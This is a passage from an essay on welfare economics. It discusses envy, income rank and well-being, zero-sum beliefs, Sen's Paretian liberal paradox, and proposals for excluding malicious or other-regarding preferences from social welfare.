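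The experiment also tests the idea that people treat others' incomes mainly as a sign of what they might soon earn themselves. If low-paid employees had done so, learning their colleagues' salaries should have pleased them, but it displeased them. Card and colleagues note that the idea could still hold if employees expect higher pay but dread having to bargain for it.

Part of the dissatisfaction may be about fairness, since one of the three questions in the satisfaction measure was about whether the department set pay fairly. An employee who thinks pay is set unfairly, like the players who burned unearned gifts in the laboratory, has no reason to object when everyone gets the same rise.

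Norway's tax records had long been public, but in 2001 newspapers made them searchable online, so anyone could look up a neighbour's income from home. Using surveys from 1985 to 2013, *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* (Perez-Truglia, 2020) estimated that this change widened the gap in happiness between richer and poorer people by 29% and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%. The gaps could have widened because the rich became happier, the poor became less happy, or both, whereas in California only the lower-paid employees reacted to pay disclosure.

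Happiness surveys measure how people feel, not what they prefer. A man may be less happy because his sister earns more than he does and still want her to have the job. The surveys can therefore overstate how many people would object to others' gains.

### Rank and happiness in 109 countries

*Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being* (Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown, 2026) analysed answers from over 90,000 people in 109 countries to test whether well-being depends on how much people earn, how far they fall behind those who earn more, or their income rank, which depends only on how many people earn more. In 80% of countries, rank predicted well-being better than either alternative. In the pooled data, moving from the bottom to the top of a country's income ranking was associated with a life rating 0.97 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10, roughly twice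 the difference between being unemployed and having a full-time job.

In most countries, the size of the gaps between incomes made no detectable difference to people's satisfaction. For example, a person earning $20,000 would be just as satisfied if two others earned $40,000 and $50,000 as if they earned $30,000 and $40,000. *No meta-analytical effect of economic inequality on well-being or mental health* (Sommet, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 168 studies with over 11 million participants and found that people in more unequal areas did not report lower well-being. This may be because only rank matters, since gaps can widen without changing anyone's rank. But we would expect the same result if people didn't compare incomes at all.

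The evidence for rank also depends on how one analyses the data. Income and rank rise together so closely within a country that they are almost impossible to separate, so Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues compared people in different countries and adjusted for national development. Without this adjustment, the amount people earned also mattered. When they adjusted incomes for household size, rank no longer had a significant effect. They suggest that people compare visible incomes rather than adjusted ones, which is a plausible explanation but one made after the fact.

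Rank mattered more than three times as much in the most materialistic countries as in the least, and about 80% less in countries with the highest civic engagement. It also mattered more in poorer countries. *On relative income and life satisfaction*, which covers 101 countries, likewise finds that relative income matters less in rich countries and absolute income matters more, contrary to Hirsch's prediction. These results compare countries at one time rather than tracking them as they get richer, but they don't support the worry that growth strengthens comparisons until shared gains become impossible.

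### The Easterlin paradox

In 1974, the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer people are happier than poorer people in the same country, but that a country's happiness seems to rise little, if at all, as its income grows. He attributed this pattern, which became known as the Easterlin paradox, to people comparing their incomes with those of others. If people care only about relative income, a person gains by getting ahead of others, but nobody gains when everyone's income rises together.

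Economists disagree about the facts and the explanation. Card and colleagues cite work by Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers, who found that absolute income matters more than relative income. They also cite a study by Peter Kuhn and others, which found that people are no less happy when their neighbours win the lottery. Easterlin has replied to his critics that happiness and income move together over a few years but not over the long run.

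Even if happiness did stay flat during decades of growth, comparison with others need not be the reason. People may get used to what they have. This doesn't make one person's gain another's loss, because a man can get used to his own new kitchen without minding that his neighbour has one. People may also change how they interpret the survey scale. If they take "very happy" to mean happier than most people they know, the average answer can stay the same while everyone's life improves.

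In the data from 109 countries, average life ratings are about two points higher in the richest quarter of countries than in the poorest. Income rank within a country can't explain this gap, because the average person is in the middle everywhere. Something else that comes with national wealth must account for it, such as better health care or safer streets. If so, whole populations can become better off together, even if moving up the income ranking still makes somebody else worse off.

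### Believing that gains come at others' expense

A person may also oppose other people's gains because of a mistaken belief. Suppose a trade agreement would raise incomes in two countries, and a voter cares only about his own income. If he believes that whatever foreigners gain must come from people like him, he will vote against the agreement, though he would support it if he knew its effects. By contrast, a voter with a k of 1 would see no benefit in an equal rise for everyone, even if he predicted the effects perfectly.

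For *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) asked 20,400 US residents whether one side's gains tend to come at the other's expense. The questions covered citizens and noncitizens, trading countries, ethnic groups and income classes. People who thought so in one case tended to think so in the others, so the researchers combined the answers into one index of zero-sum thinking.

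People with stronger zero-sum beliefs were more likely to support redistribution and affirmative action, and also to want restrictions on immigration. These views are not all associated with the same party. Democrats with strong zero-sum beliefs were more likely than other Democrats to want tighter immigration controls, and Republicans with such beliefs were less opposed to redistribution than other Republicans.

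Zero-sum beliefs seem to reflect experience. People whose families had moved up the income scale held weaker zero-sum beliefs, as did people who grew up during faster economic growth, in data from 72 countries. Black Americans with enslaved ancestors held stronger zero-sum beliefs than other Black Americans. Chinoy and colleagues call slavery inherently zero-sum, or even negative-sum, so the belief that some people prosper at others' expense is sometimes correct.

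If people object to a policy because they wrongly believe it will harm them, information could in principle correct the belief and remove the objection, but this may be difficult in practice. Brown, Jacoby-Senghor and Raymundo (2022), in *If you rise, I fall*, ran nine studies with 4,197 participants and found that members of advantaged groups expected greater equality to harm them even when a policy would benefit society broadly. In experiments with invented groups, those who expected harm tended to vote against policies that would have paid them more. The belief persisted after an attempt to improve their decision-making.

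Brown and colleagues attribute these votes to a misperception, but someone who understood the policy perfectly might vote the same way to stay ahead. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by guaranteeing each participant a stated payment and checking that they believed it. Anyone who then accepted the policy would have been mistaken about its effects, while anyone who still refused would probably have a preference about their relative position that more information about the payments would not change.

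## The book that one person wants to read and another wants banned

In the cases so far, resentment and envy have blocked Pareto improvements. Preferences about other people can also create a Pareto improvement where there would otherwise be none, though few people might welcome it. Sen (1970) illustrated this in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* with *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's sexually explicit novel, which a British jury had cleared of obscenity in 1960.

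A prudish man and a lewd man, whom later writers call Prude and Lewd, have one copy of the book. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but he would be even more pleased if Prude had to. He thinks leaving it unread would be a waste.

| | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
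| Middle | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Worst | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose that society has to rank these outcomes and that what a man reads is his own business.

1. Whether Lewd reads the book or nobody does is up to Lewd. He wants to read it, so society ranks "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it".
2. Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is up to Prude. He doesn't want to, so society ranks "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it".
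3. Both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd. By the Pareto principle, society ranks "Prude reads it" above "Lewd reads it".

The ranking is circular, so whichever outcome society chooses, it ranks another one higher. Without the Pareto principle, the two men's rights would make Lewd reading the book the best outcome.

### The theorem

Sen proved that no rule for ranking outcomes can meet all of these conditions:

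- The rule works whatever preferences people have.
- If everybody prefers one outcome to another, the rule ranks it higher.
- At least two people each have a pair of outcomes that the rule always ranks as that person does, whatever others want.
- Whatever outcomes are available, the rule leaves at least one that it ranks below no other.

The condition about pairs, which Sen called minimal liberalism, requires very little. The two options in each person's pair might differ only in whether he sleeps on his back or his side.

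The proof has three cases. If two people have the right to decide between the same two outcomes, their rights conflict when they disagree. If their pairs share one outcome, preferences like Prude's and Lewd's produce a circle. If the pairs don't overlap, let Ana decide between P and Q, and Ben between R and S. Suppose Ana ranks the outcomes S, P, Q, R from best to worst, Ben ranks them Q, R, S, P, and everybody else shares one of these rankings. Ana's right puts P above Q, and Ben's puts R above S. The Pareto principle completes the circle by putting Q above R and S above P, because everybody has those preferences.

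List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, argues that Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom is formally very similar to Sen's condition and also leads to a version of the paradox. According to the science website Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that rights can conflict with the Pareto principle even when people describe outcomes differently, as Prude and Lewd do when one sees corruption and the other sees education.

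### An improvement that neither reader would choose for himself

If each man decides for himself, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't. Taking the book from Lewd and making Prude read it is then a Pareto improvement. But if they cared only about their own reading, both would be worse off, because Lewd loses a book he wants to read and Prude has to read one that disgusts him.

The conflict arises only if each man cares more about whether the other reads the book than about whether he reads it himself. Suppose Prude loses 1 unit of utility if he reads it and m if Lewd does, while Lewd gains 1 if he reads it and n if Prude does. Moving the book from Lewd to Prude then changes Prude's utility by m − 1 and Lewd's by n − 1, so both gain only if m and n are both above 1.

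If the two can pay each other, however, a Pareto improvement is possible even when only one of them cares what the other reads. Suppose Lewd doesn't care what Prude reads and values reading the book at £10, while Prude would pay up to £20 to stop him. If Prude pays Lewd £15 not to read it, each is £5 better off than if Lewd had read it.

Hostile preferences can therefore make too many changes count as Pareto improvements, as well as too few. Ray and Vohra's efficiency result doesn't apply to hostile preferences about what other people do.

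The theorem doesn't settle which principle to give up. Sen concluded that people with liberal values may have to abandon the Pareto principle. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell found a similar conflict between the Pareto principle and notions of fairness, but they treat it as an argument against those notions, including liberal rights.

### Letting them sign a contract

Many critics reply that Prude and Lewd could make a deal in which Prude promises to read the book and Lewd promises not to. In *Lewd and Prude*, Holbo (2009) discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen's retelling and finds nothing illiberal in such a deal. Free people may make foolish agreements, and Holbo thinks this one only shows that the two are "prize idiots".

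Whether they would keep the agreement depends on whether only one person can ever read the book. If so, they don't need a contract. Prude can choose first, and he will read it himself because he knows that Lewd will if he doesn't. But Holbo finds this restriction odd, and Lewd could still read an ordinary copy after Prude had finished. If both can read it, the possibilities are as follows, with m and n both equal to 2 and Prude's utility listed first.

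| | Lewd leaves the book alone | Lewd reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Prude reads it | −1, 2 | −3, 3 |
| Prude leaves it alone | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |

Prude and Lewd are in a prisoner's dilemma, with breaking the agreement in place of confessing, so they would need either trust or enforcement. Enforcement would be unpleasant, because somebody would have to check that Prude was really reading and that Lewd wasn't reading in bed. One commenter on Holbo's post says that if Lewd picked up the book a week later, the state would have to fine him, and imprison him if he refused to pay. The commenter thinks a liberal state should refuse to enforce some voluntary contracts, such as those that pay drug addicts to be sterilised. Holbo answers that a state can rule out extreme contracts, such as selling oneself into slavery, and still enforce some stupid ones.

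The Pareto principle ranks Prude reading the book above Lewd reading it, whether or not the two men have agreed to anything. A planner who followed it could hand Prude the book without asking him. A private agreement that both men keep voluntarily seems harmless, but anyone who approves of it only because both men consented is relying on something the principle doesn't require.

### Making rights alienable

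In *A Pareto-Consistent Libertarian Claim* (1974), the philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed that a person's right should lapse if using it would backfire. Suppose someone uses a right to reject one outcome in favour of another. The right lapses if other people's rights or the Pareto principle would then lead to a different outcome that he likes no better than the one he rejected.

Prude's right backfires in this way. If he uses it to avoid reading the book, nobody reads it, and Lewd can then use his own right to read it. Prude likes that outcome even less than reading the book himself, so his right lapses. Lewd keeps his right, because the Pareto principle would replace his reading with Prude's, which Lewd likes even more. Society can now rank Prude reading the book first, Lewd reading it second and nobody reading it third, without a cycle.

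This makes rights consistent with the Pareto principle whatever people prefer, but Prude ends up with the book. His preferences alone count as giving up his right, whether or not he agrees to it. He would lose the right even if he declared that he would never read the book and never bargain about it. The loss also depends on what Lewd wants, because if Lewd had no wish to read the book, Prude could refuse it without consequences and would keep his right.

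### Setting meddlesome preferences aside

In *Liberal Values and Independence* (1975), Julian Blau calls people meddlesome if they oppose someone else's choice about a private matter more strongly than they care about their own. He can identify them just from how they rank the outcomes. Prude ranks nobody reading the book one place above reading it himself and two places above Lewd reading it, so he cares more about Lewd's reading than his own. Lewd ranks reading it himself one place above nobody reading it, and Prude reading it two places above nobody reading it. Both are therefore meddlesome, and with two people the paradox arises only if both are.

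One response is to suspend meddlers' rights. Both men meddle, so neither would have a say over his own reading, and only the Pareto principle would remain. It rules out Lewd reading the book but doesn't settle whether Prude should. The opposite response is to keep the rights and ignore the men's preferences about each other's reading. Nobody then has a reason to move the book from Lewd to Prude, so Lewd reads it.

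Ignoring the meddling gives the answer most liberals want, but some meddling is hard to dismiss. A woman who would rather go without dinner than watch her husband drink himself to death may be meddlesome by Blau's test. The test also works less well in larger groups, because three people can produce a circular ranking even if none of them is meddlesome by that test.

*The Distribution of Rights in Society* finds neither Gibbard's nor Blau's proposal completely satisfactory. It offers alternatives but concedes that they too have deficiencies, and that we may have to choose the proposals whose deficiencies are least damaging.

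### Preferences that people don't want counted

Sen's own solution, in *Liberty, Unanimity and Rights* (1976), distinguishes having a preference from wanting it to count, and leaves that choice to the people involved. Lewd might say that he would love Prude to read the book, but that what Prude reads is none of his business. If Lewd asks society to ignore this preference, the Pareto principle no longer favours giving the book to Prude, because Lewd's preference for that no longer counts. Lewd then reads the book, and neither man is forced to read it or give it up.

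Only one of them has to show this restraint. Prude could do so instead, by accepting that what Lewd reads is Lewd's affair, even though it horrifies him. In general, the conflict disappears if at least one person respects everybody's rights in this way. Sen (1996), in *Rights*, adds that the paradox can affect how we interpret "preference" and "unanimity". If two people agree about an outcome but one of them doesn't want his preference to count, it is doubtful whether their agreement is a reason to bring it about.

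This solution's weakness is that it depends on people's character. If Prude sincerely believes that the book will ruin Lewd, he may see no reason why his concern should be ignored, and if Lewd is equally determined, the cycle remains. Sen had already suggested in 1970 that liberty may depend less on rules for social choice than on people learning to respect each other's personal choices.

### Rights as permitted actions

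Other critics think that Sen misdescribed rights. For Robert Nozick and Peter Gärdenfors, a right to read a book is permission to read it or not, together with a duty on others not to interfere. It doesn't give anyone control over how society ranks outcomes. Sugden likewise argues in *Liberty, Preference, and Choice* (1985) that Sen's theorem rests on a misleading description of liberty and that a defence Sen published in 1983 fails.

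*Individual Rights Revisited* (Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura, 1992) gives an example in which the two ideas can lead to different conclusions. Ana and Ben each choose a white or a blue shirt without knowing the other's preferences. Ben would most like to wear blue while Ana wears white. He likes it less if both wear white, and least of all if both wear blue. Being cautious, he avoids the worst result by wearing white, and Ana does the same for similar reasons. Since Ana wore white, Ben would have preferred his blue shirt, so if his right in Sen's sense covers this choice, society has violated it even though nobody stopped him from wearing blue.

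Gibbard also showed that rights in Sen's sense can conflict with each other even without the Pareto principle. Suppose Ana wants to wear a different colour from Ben, and Ben wants to match her. If each has the final say over their own shirt, Ana's right rules out every combination in which the colours match, and Ben's rules out every combination in which they differ, so no combination is left. If rights are permissions instead, each picks a shirt and one of them doesn't get the result they wanted.

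*Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics* (Pattanaik and Xu, 2006) traces such problems to the assumption that a person's right over two outcomes still applies when other outcomes are available. If the right applied only when those two were the only outcomes available, it would fit the shirt example better. But the book example always has three outcomes, so neither man's right would have any effect.

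Pattanaik and Xu also doubt that the single book is a good example of private choice, because somebody has to decide who gets it. If each man has his own copy, both can exercise their permissions. Prude leaves his unread, Lewd reads his, and society doesn't need to rank the outcomes. But both men would still prefer Prude to be the only reader, so treating rights as permissions removes the circular ranking but not the conflict between individual freedom and Pareto efficiency.

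A list of permitted actions may also miss part of what rights protect. Pattanaik and Xu give the example of an employer who may dismiss a worker, but not because of the worker's religion. Similarly, if Prude employed Lewd and could sack him for reading the book, Lewd's right to read it would be worth little. We would have to know Prude's motive to tell whether a dismissal violated that right.

Sen objected that treating rights as rules of procedure makes them too inflexible because it rules out trade-offs, such as violating one person's right in order to prevent worse violations of other people's rights. *Rights: Why Do They Matter, and to Whom?* answers that if rights matter because they are terms people could agree on, there are good reasons to refuse such trade-offs.

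How often rights conflict with the Pareto principle depends on which actions a society protects. *Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (1996) considers rights that everyone in a community agrees to when writing a constitution. It finds that if the community chooses well which actions to protect, conflicts will be unlikely, and small when they occur. This seems plausible for private reading, since few people care more about their neighbours' books than about their own. It is less reassuring about religion, because many people have been willing to fight over how others worship.

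## Leaving malicious preferences out of the count

Sen's remedy for the paradox works only if somebody asks society to ignore some of his own preferences, and a spiteful person is unlikely to ask. Others have proposed that society ignore malicious preferences whether or not the people who hold them agree. Removing some preferences before counting the rest is called laundering preferences.

Leaving out malicious preferences makes Pareto improvements easier to find. In the first example, if Ben's spite doesn't count, the move from W to X is a Pareto improvement again because he loses no goods. A country whose income rises by £110 billion no longer has to pay its one misanthrope £10 billion.

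Tuzet (2024), in *Preferences, Self-Regarding and Other-Regarding*, defends a revised definition of Pareto efficiency along these lines, which separates people's preferences about themselves from their preferences about others. He discusses the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's critique of the Pareto criterion's demand for unanimity, and builds on John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows society to restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others.

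### Goodwill as the reason for counting preferences

The best-known proposal to exclude malicious preferences comes from the utilitarian economist John Harsanyi. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977, reprinted in 1982), he excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice from social utility, the quantity that a utilitarian tries to maximise.

Harsanyi thought our moral obligations to others rest on goodwill and sympathy. If I feel goodwill towards Ben, I have a reason to help him get what he wants. But no amount of goodwill can oblige me to help him hurt Ana just because he would enjoy it. Ben still belongs to the moral community, so his hunger and his toothache count as much as anyone's, and only his hostile preferences are left out.

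The exclusion is awkward for Harsanyi because he otherwise insisted on judging what is good for people by their own preferences. Heath (1988) quotes his rule that a sympathetic observer must judge an action's consequences by the attitudes and wants of the people affected. An observer who followed this rule without exception would have to count Ana's humiliation as a benefit to Ben.

Harsanyi allows some corrections to what people say they want. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he argues that welfare economics should use informed preferences, meaning the ones a person would have if he knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. A man with pneumonia may ask for a useless drug because he thinks it will cure him, but his informed preference is for the drug that works. Harsanyi also dismisses spurious preferences, such as those of a compulsive hand-washer, or fashionable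 tastes people have talked themselves into.

These corrections would remove some hostile preferences, such as that of the voter who opposes a trade agreement because he wrongly believes that foreigners gain at his expense. Harsanyi also mentions people who resented a bad teacher and years later resent a stranger with a similar accent, which he says makes no sense. But the landowner who put up a fence to block his neighbour's sun may understand exactly what it does to her vegetables. His preference is then informed and genuine, so Harsanyi needs the separate argument from goodwill to exclude it.

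### Bentham's answer: count it and outweigh it

Bentham would have counted the landowner's pleasure. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he wrote of the pleasure a man takes in his enemy's pain that "even this wretched pleasure, taken by itself, is good". He added that it may be faint and brief, and that it tends to have painful consequences. On this view, cruelty is wrong because the victim's suffering outweighs the pleasure.

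Bentham's view has the advantage that nobody has to decide which pleasures are respectable. It may also seem right when there is no victim. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart imagined a universe containing a single being, who falsely believes that others exist and are in torment, and delights in the thought. Smart thought this universe was better than one in which the same being was miserable.

If sadistic pleasures count, enough small ones can outweigh any amount of suffering. Suppose that a victim in an arena loses 1,000 units of utility and each spectator gains 0.1. With 5,000 spectators, the show does more harm than good, but with 50,000, their pleasure adds up to 5,000 and outweighs the suffering. A follower of Bentham could reply that the crowd goes home more brutal and that everyone else fears being the next victim. This may be true, but someone who thinks the show is wrong probably doesn't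 want that to depend on the size of the crowd. Harsanyi gives the spectators' sadistic enjoyment no weight, however many of them there are.

Anyone who relies on the Pareto criterion alone can't use Bentham's approach, because under that criterion nothing can outweigh a malicious objection. They can only exclude such objections or buy the objectors' consent.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng takes a position between Bentham's and Harsanyi's. Commenting on Harsanyi, he argues that social evaluation should ignore what he calls non-affective altruism and malice, meaning concern for other people's welfare that goes beyond its effect on one's own. If a man is happier when his rival fails, that happiness is part of his welfare and still counts, but a wish for the rival to fail after the man's own death, when he will never know about it, doesn't.

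### Counting some people twice

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin had a different reason for excluding malicious preferences, which would also exclude kind ones. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he called a preference personal if it is about one's own enjoyment of some good, and external if it is about what other people should get. In one of his examples, a town must choose between a theatre and a swimming pool. Some residents don't swim but want the pool because they admire athletes. If their preference counts, each swimmer benefits from an admirer's preference as well as his own, which Dworkin considered a form of double counting.

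The effect can be large when some people are more popular than others. Suppose a treatment is worth 10 to each of two sick children. One has ten relatives who each care about her with a weight of 0.5, and the other is an orphan whom nobody knows. If we add up everybody's utility, treating the first child is worth 10 + 10 × 5 = 60, and treating the orphan is worth 10. Hostility has the opposite effect. If fifty people each have a spite weight of 0.02 towards a man, their annoyance cancels any benefit he receives, as if he didn't count. Dworkin thought such a result violates each person's right to equal concern.

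H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, objected in 1979 that nobody is counted twice. The non-swimmer who votes for the pool has one preference, which is counted once, like the swimmer's. Ignoring it would give the non-swimmer less weight than he should have. Hart seems right that the arithmetic contains no error. The problem in the example of the two children is that a child's illness matters more if more people love her, and one can object to this without calling it double counting.

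Some of the relatives' stake is also hard to dismiss as external. A mother whose child dies may be unable to sleep or work for years, and these are losses in her own life. Ng's distinction accounts for this by keeping her grief in the count and leaving out only the part of her preference that doesn't affect her own happiness.

Many economists routinely exclude other-regarding preferences. *What is the general Welfare?* (Manski 2025) quotes the economist Marc Fleurbaey's explanation that excluding them prevents the allocation of resources from depending on "the contingent distribution of benevolent and malevolent feelings". Harsanyi later decided to exclude friendly preferences about others too.

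If friendly preferences are excluded, the earlier tax on a hundred rich people is no longer a Pareto improvement. It was one only because the rich cared about the poor, and if that concern doesn't count, each rich person is worse off. One can still defend the tax on the ground that the poor gain more than the rich lose, but not on the ground that it benefits everybody.

### Deciding what is malicious

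If society excludes only malicious preferences, somebody has to decide which ones are malicious. A widow might want her husband's killer to spend twenty years in prison, even if this would deter nobody. She wants the killer to be worse off and would gain nothing material from it, but people would disagree about whether she wants revenge or justice.

Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* separates spite, envy and malice from "altruistic punishment", in which people punish someone for breaking a social norm. It describes antisocial preferences as sharing a willingness to make others worse off even when this also makes oneself worse off. But a player who pays to punish a freeloader is also willing to do that. The two cases differ in motive and in what the harmed person did first, and experimenters have found such motives hard to separate even in the laboratory.

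Envy is just as difficult, because it can be hard to tell from resentment. Harsanyi listed the two together, but John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) had argued that resentment is a moral feeling, because a resentful person believes that someone has wronged him. Either feeling could explain why players burned other people's unearned gifts. An official with the power to launder preferences could dismiss every complaint about inequality as envy, and a rich official would be tempted to do so.

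Dworkin's broader exclusion makes it unnecessary to judge whether a preference is malicious, but it also excludes objections to cruelty. Suppose some people enjoy dogfights and everyone else wants to ban them. The wish to ban them is a preference about what other people do, so it doesn't count, while the spectators' enjoyment may count as a personal preference. The dogs' suffering could decide whether to ban the fights if it counts, but Hockett (2008), in *Pareto versus Welfare*, remarks that most theorists of social welfare leave animals' preferences out.

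Robert Goodin, a political theorist, tried to show in his essay *Laundering Preferences* (1986) that filtering preferences is compatible with giving people what they want. People have preferences about their preferences, as when a man wishes he weren't jealous. They also launder their preferences in public, where they have to give reasons that others might accept. A landowner at a planning meeting is more likely to talk about privacy than to say he wants to kill his neighbour's vegetables.

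Goodin distinguished filters on the preferences that enter a decision from filters on its results. A constitutional right is a filter on results, since it prohibits certain outcomes whatever people's reasons for wanting them. A right to sunlight would protect the neighbour from the fence without anyone having to examine the landowner's motives. But it would also stop a landowner who needed the fence to keep out wolves, and it wouldn't stop the malicious landowner from ruining the vegetables some other way.

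One can also refuse to launder preferences at all. Manski argues that economists should study social welfare functions that reflect the variety of people's actual preferences, and he accepts that some people favour discrimination against certain groups. He quotes Ernst Fehr and Gary Charness, who ask whether economics isn't built on a commitment to respecting people's preferences. They are discussing altruism and aversion to inequality, and Manski also concentrates on preferences for equity, but the same commitment would equally require counting spite.

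### Deferring to people about their own lives

Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, derives the exclusion of other-regarding preferences from a principle about freedom, without deciding whether any of them are malicious. Under this principle, which he calls *individual sovereignty*, if two options differ only in what happens to one person, society must rank them as that person does.

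The principle also covers risks. A car passenger and society may agree that he would be better off uninjured, but society might worry more than he does about a small chance of injury and require him to wear a seat belt. If his choice doesn't affect anyone else's prospects, this requirement violates his sovereignty.

Mori assumes that people and society evaluate risks by expected utility, the average of the possible outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. His other main assumption is that nobody cares about correlations between their own outcome and other people's. For example, if a fair coin decides what Ana and Ben get, Ana doesn't care whether Ben wins when she wins or when she loses.

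| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Ana 10, Ben 10 | Ana 0, Ben 0 |
| Gamble 2 | Ana 10, Ben 0 | Ana 0, Ben 10 |

In both gambles, Ana and Ben each have an even chance of getting 10. If Ana has a constant spite weight s towards Ben, her expected utility is 5 − 5s either way, so she satisfies the assumption. If she is envious and minds only when Ben has more than she does, she prefers the first gamble, because he never has more in it. The theorem therefore covers simple spite, but not envy or aversion to inequality between herself and others. The assumption still allows her to care about inequality among other people.

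Under this assumption, a person's utility is the sum of a self-regarding part, which depends only on their own outcome, and an other-regarding part, which depends only on everybody else's:

uᵢ(x) = uᵢᵢ(xᵢ) + uᵢ,₋ᵢ(x₋ᵢ).

Mori proves that if any combination of individual outcomes is possible, society respects everyone's sovereignty if and only if its utility is a weighted sum of the self-regarding parts,

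u₀(x) = w₁u₁₁(x₁) + w₂u₂₂(x₂) + … + wₙuₙₙ(xₙ),

with positive weights.

If everyone's outcome except Ana's is fixed, society must rank her prospects as she does, so its utility has to rise and fall in proportion to her self-regarding utility. That proportion cannot depend on what other people have. Ana is indifferent between the two gambles above, and only her preferences could matter, because Ben's prospects are the same in both. Society must therefore be indifferent too, which would be impossible if it gave Ana's outcome more weight when Ben had 10 than when he had 0. Applying the same reasoning to each person in turn gives the sum.

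Sovereignty only requires society to ignore other people's views when one person's life is at stake. The theorem shows that society must then ignore those views in every other decision too, except in setting the weights.

Leaving malicious preferences out of the count also means giving up the Pareto principle. Suppose that a hundred people ride motorcycles. Each gains 10 units of utility from riding without a helmet, even allowing for the risk, and loses 0.2 for each other person who does so. If only Ana takes off her helmet, only her outcome changes, so society must approve. The same applies to everyone else in turn, so society must prefer that nobody wears a helmet. But each person then gains 10 and loses 99 × 0.2 = 19.8, so all hundred would prefer that everybody wore one. As in Sen's example, respecting each person's choice leads to an outcome that everybody likes less. The result is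 the same whether people worry about the other riders or resent their fun.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that theorems in normative economics help clarify values but do not oblige anyone to accept them. Mori says that someone who thinks other-regarding preferences should count for more can read his theorem as an argument against such a strong principle of freedom.

The theorem also depends on which outcomes are possible. If three people must each live in a different one of three houses, nobody can move without someone else moving too. If Ana would hate to leave the sunny house, we can't tell from her ranking of the possible arrangements whether she wants the sun or wants to keep it from the others. Since no two arrangements differ in only one person's house, sovereignty places no restriction on society's ranking. If there is a fourth, empty house, people can move one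 at a time and the theorem applies again.

### Setting the weights

The theorem leaves open how much weight each person's self-regarding utility should get. Mori proposes using other-regarding preferences to decide. If one person thinks that an improvement for Ben matters twice as much as one for Cleo, and another thinks it matters half as much, society treats them as equally important. In general, society's ratio between two people is the geometric mean of everybody's ratios. For three or more people, Mori proves that this is the only rule that meets three conditions:

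- When only some people's outcomes are at stake, society's ranking depends only on everyone's preferences about those people.
- If everybody has the same preferences, society has them too.
- It makes no difference who holds which preferences.

The rule can override a unanimous preference even when nobody is malicious. In one of Mori's examples, three people put the following weights on each other's self-regarding utility.

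| | Weight on Ana | Weight on Ben | Weight on Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1/8 |
| Cleo | 1 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Society | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Suppose that under some change Ana loses 1.1 and Ben and Cleo gain 1 each. Ana is generous and counts the change as a gain of 0.9. Ben and Cleo each count it as a gain of 0.025. But society counts it as a loss of 0.1 and rejects it.

This way of setting the weights assumes that everyone is at least slightly altruistic towards everyone else, so it doesn't cover misanthropes. If one person put a weight of zero on Ben, the geometric mean would be zero, and Ben's interests would count for nothing no matter how much others cared about him. With negative weights, the mean may not exist. Mori's theorem about sovereignty does apply to misanthropes, but society would have to set the weights another way, such as by treating everyone's gains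 in goods as equally important.

Prejudice can affect the weights even if nobody is a misanthrope. If nine people in ten care half as much about members of a minority as about everyone else, and the rest care about everyone equally, the minority's interests get only about 54% of the normal weight. Mori acknowledges this problem and adds that someone with many friends could count for more than someone with few, which was also Dworkin's worry. He suggests that if the rule describes how existing political systems work, it helps explain why they need courts and constitutions that respond less directly to what people prefer.

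### When society must copy people's views of each other

Eden and Piacquadio (2025), in *The Ethical Mirror*, keep the Pareto principle and reach almost the opposite conclusion. They show that any social ranking that satisfies the principle must closely follow people's ethical views. For example, people's dislike of income inequality among strangers narrowly limits how much the ranking can favour or oppose inequality. If people are paternalistic about each other's choices, the ranking must be paternalistic too.

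The motorcycle example shows how this can happen. Each person's enjoyment of riding without a helmet appears once in the total, while other people's views about it appear 99 times. All hundred people therefore prefer helmets for everyone, and any ranking that respects the Pareto principle must place that option higher. Mori reports that Eden and Piacquadio also divide each person's utility into a self-regarding and an other-regarding part, and find that the other-regarding parts determine the social ranking almost entirely. In Mori's own theorem, the other-regarding parts affect only the weights.

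Paternalism and aversion to inequality are not malicious, and few people would call spite an ethical view. But other-regarding preferences, including hostile ones, dominate the total because there are so many of them. In a group of 101 people who each have a spite weight of 0.02 towards every other member, λ is 2, so each person would prefer that everyone, themselves included, lost a pound. Any ranking that counts these preferences and respects the Pareto principle must favour the loss.

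A defender of the Pareto principle could still avoid this result by limiting the principle to ethical views, or to friendly ones. Someone would then have to decide which views are ethical or friendly, as under Harsanyi's proposal.

### Overriding a unanimous preference

Kaplow and Shavell give the most general argument against laundering. In *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (2001), they argue that a criterion conflicts with the Pareto principle whenever it depends on anything besides people's utilities. They assume that there is some good, such as money, that makes everyone better off when everyone gets more of it, and that a tiny amount of it makes only a tiny difference to the criterion.

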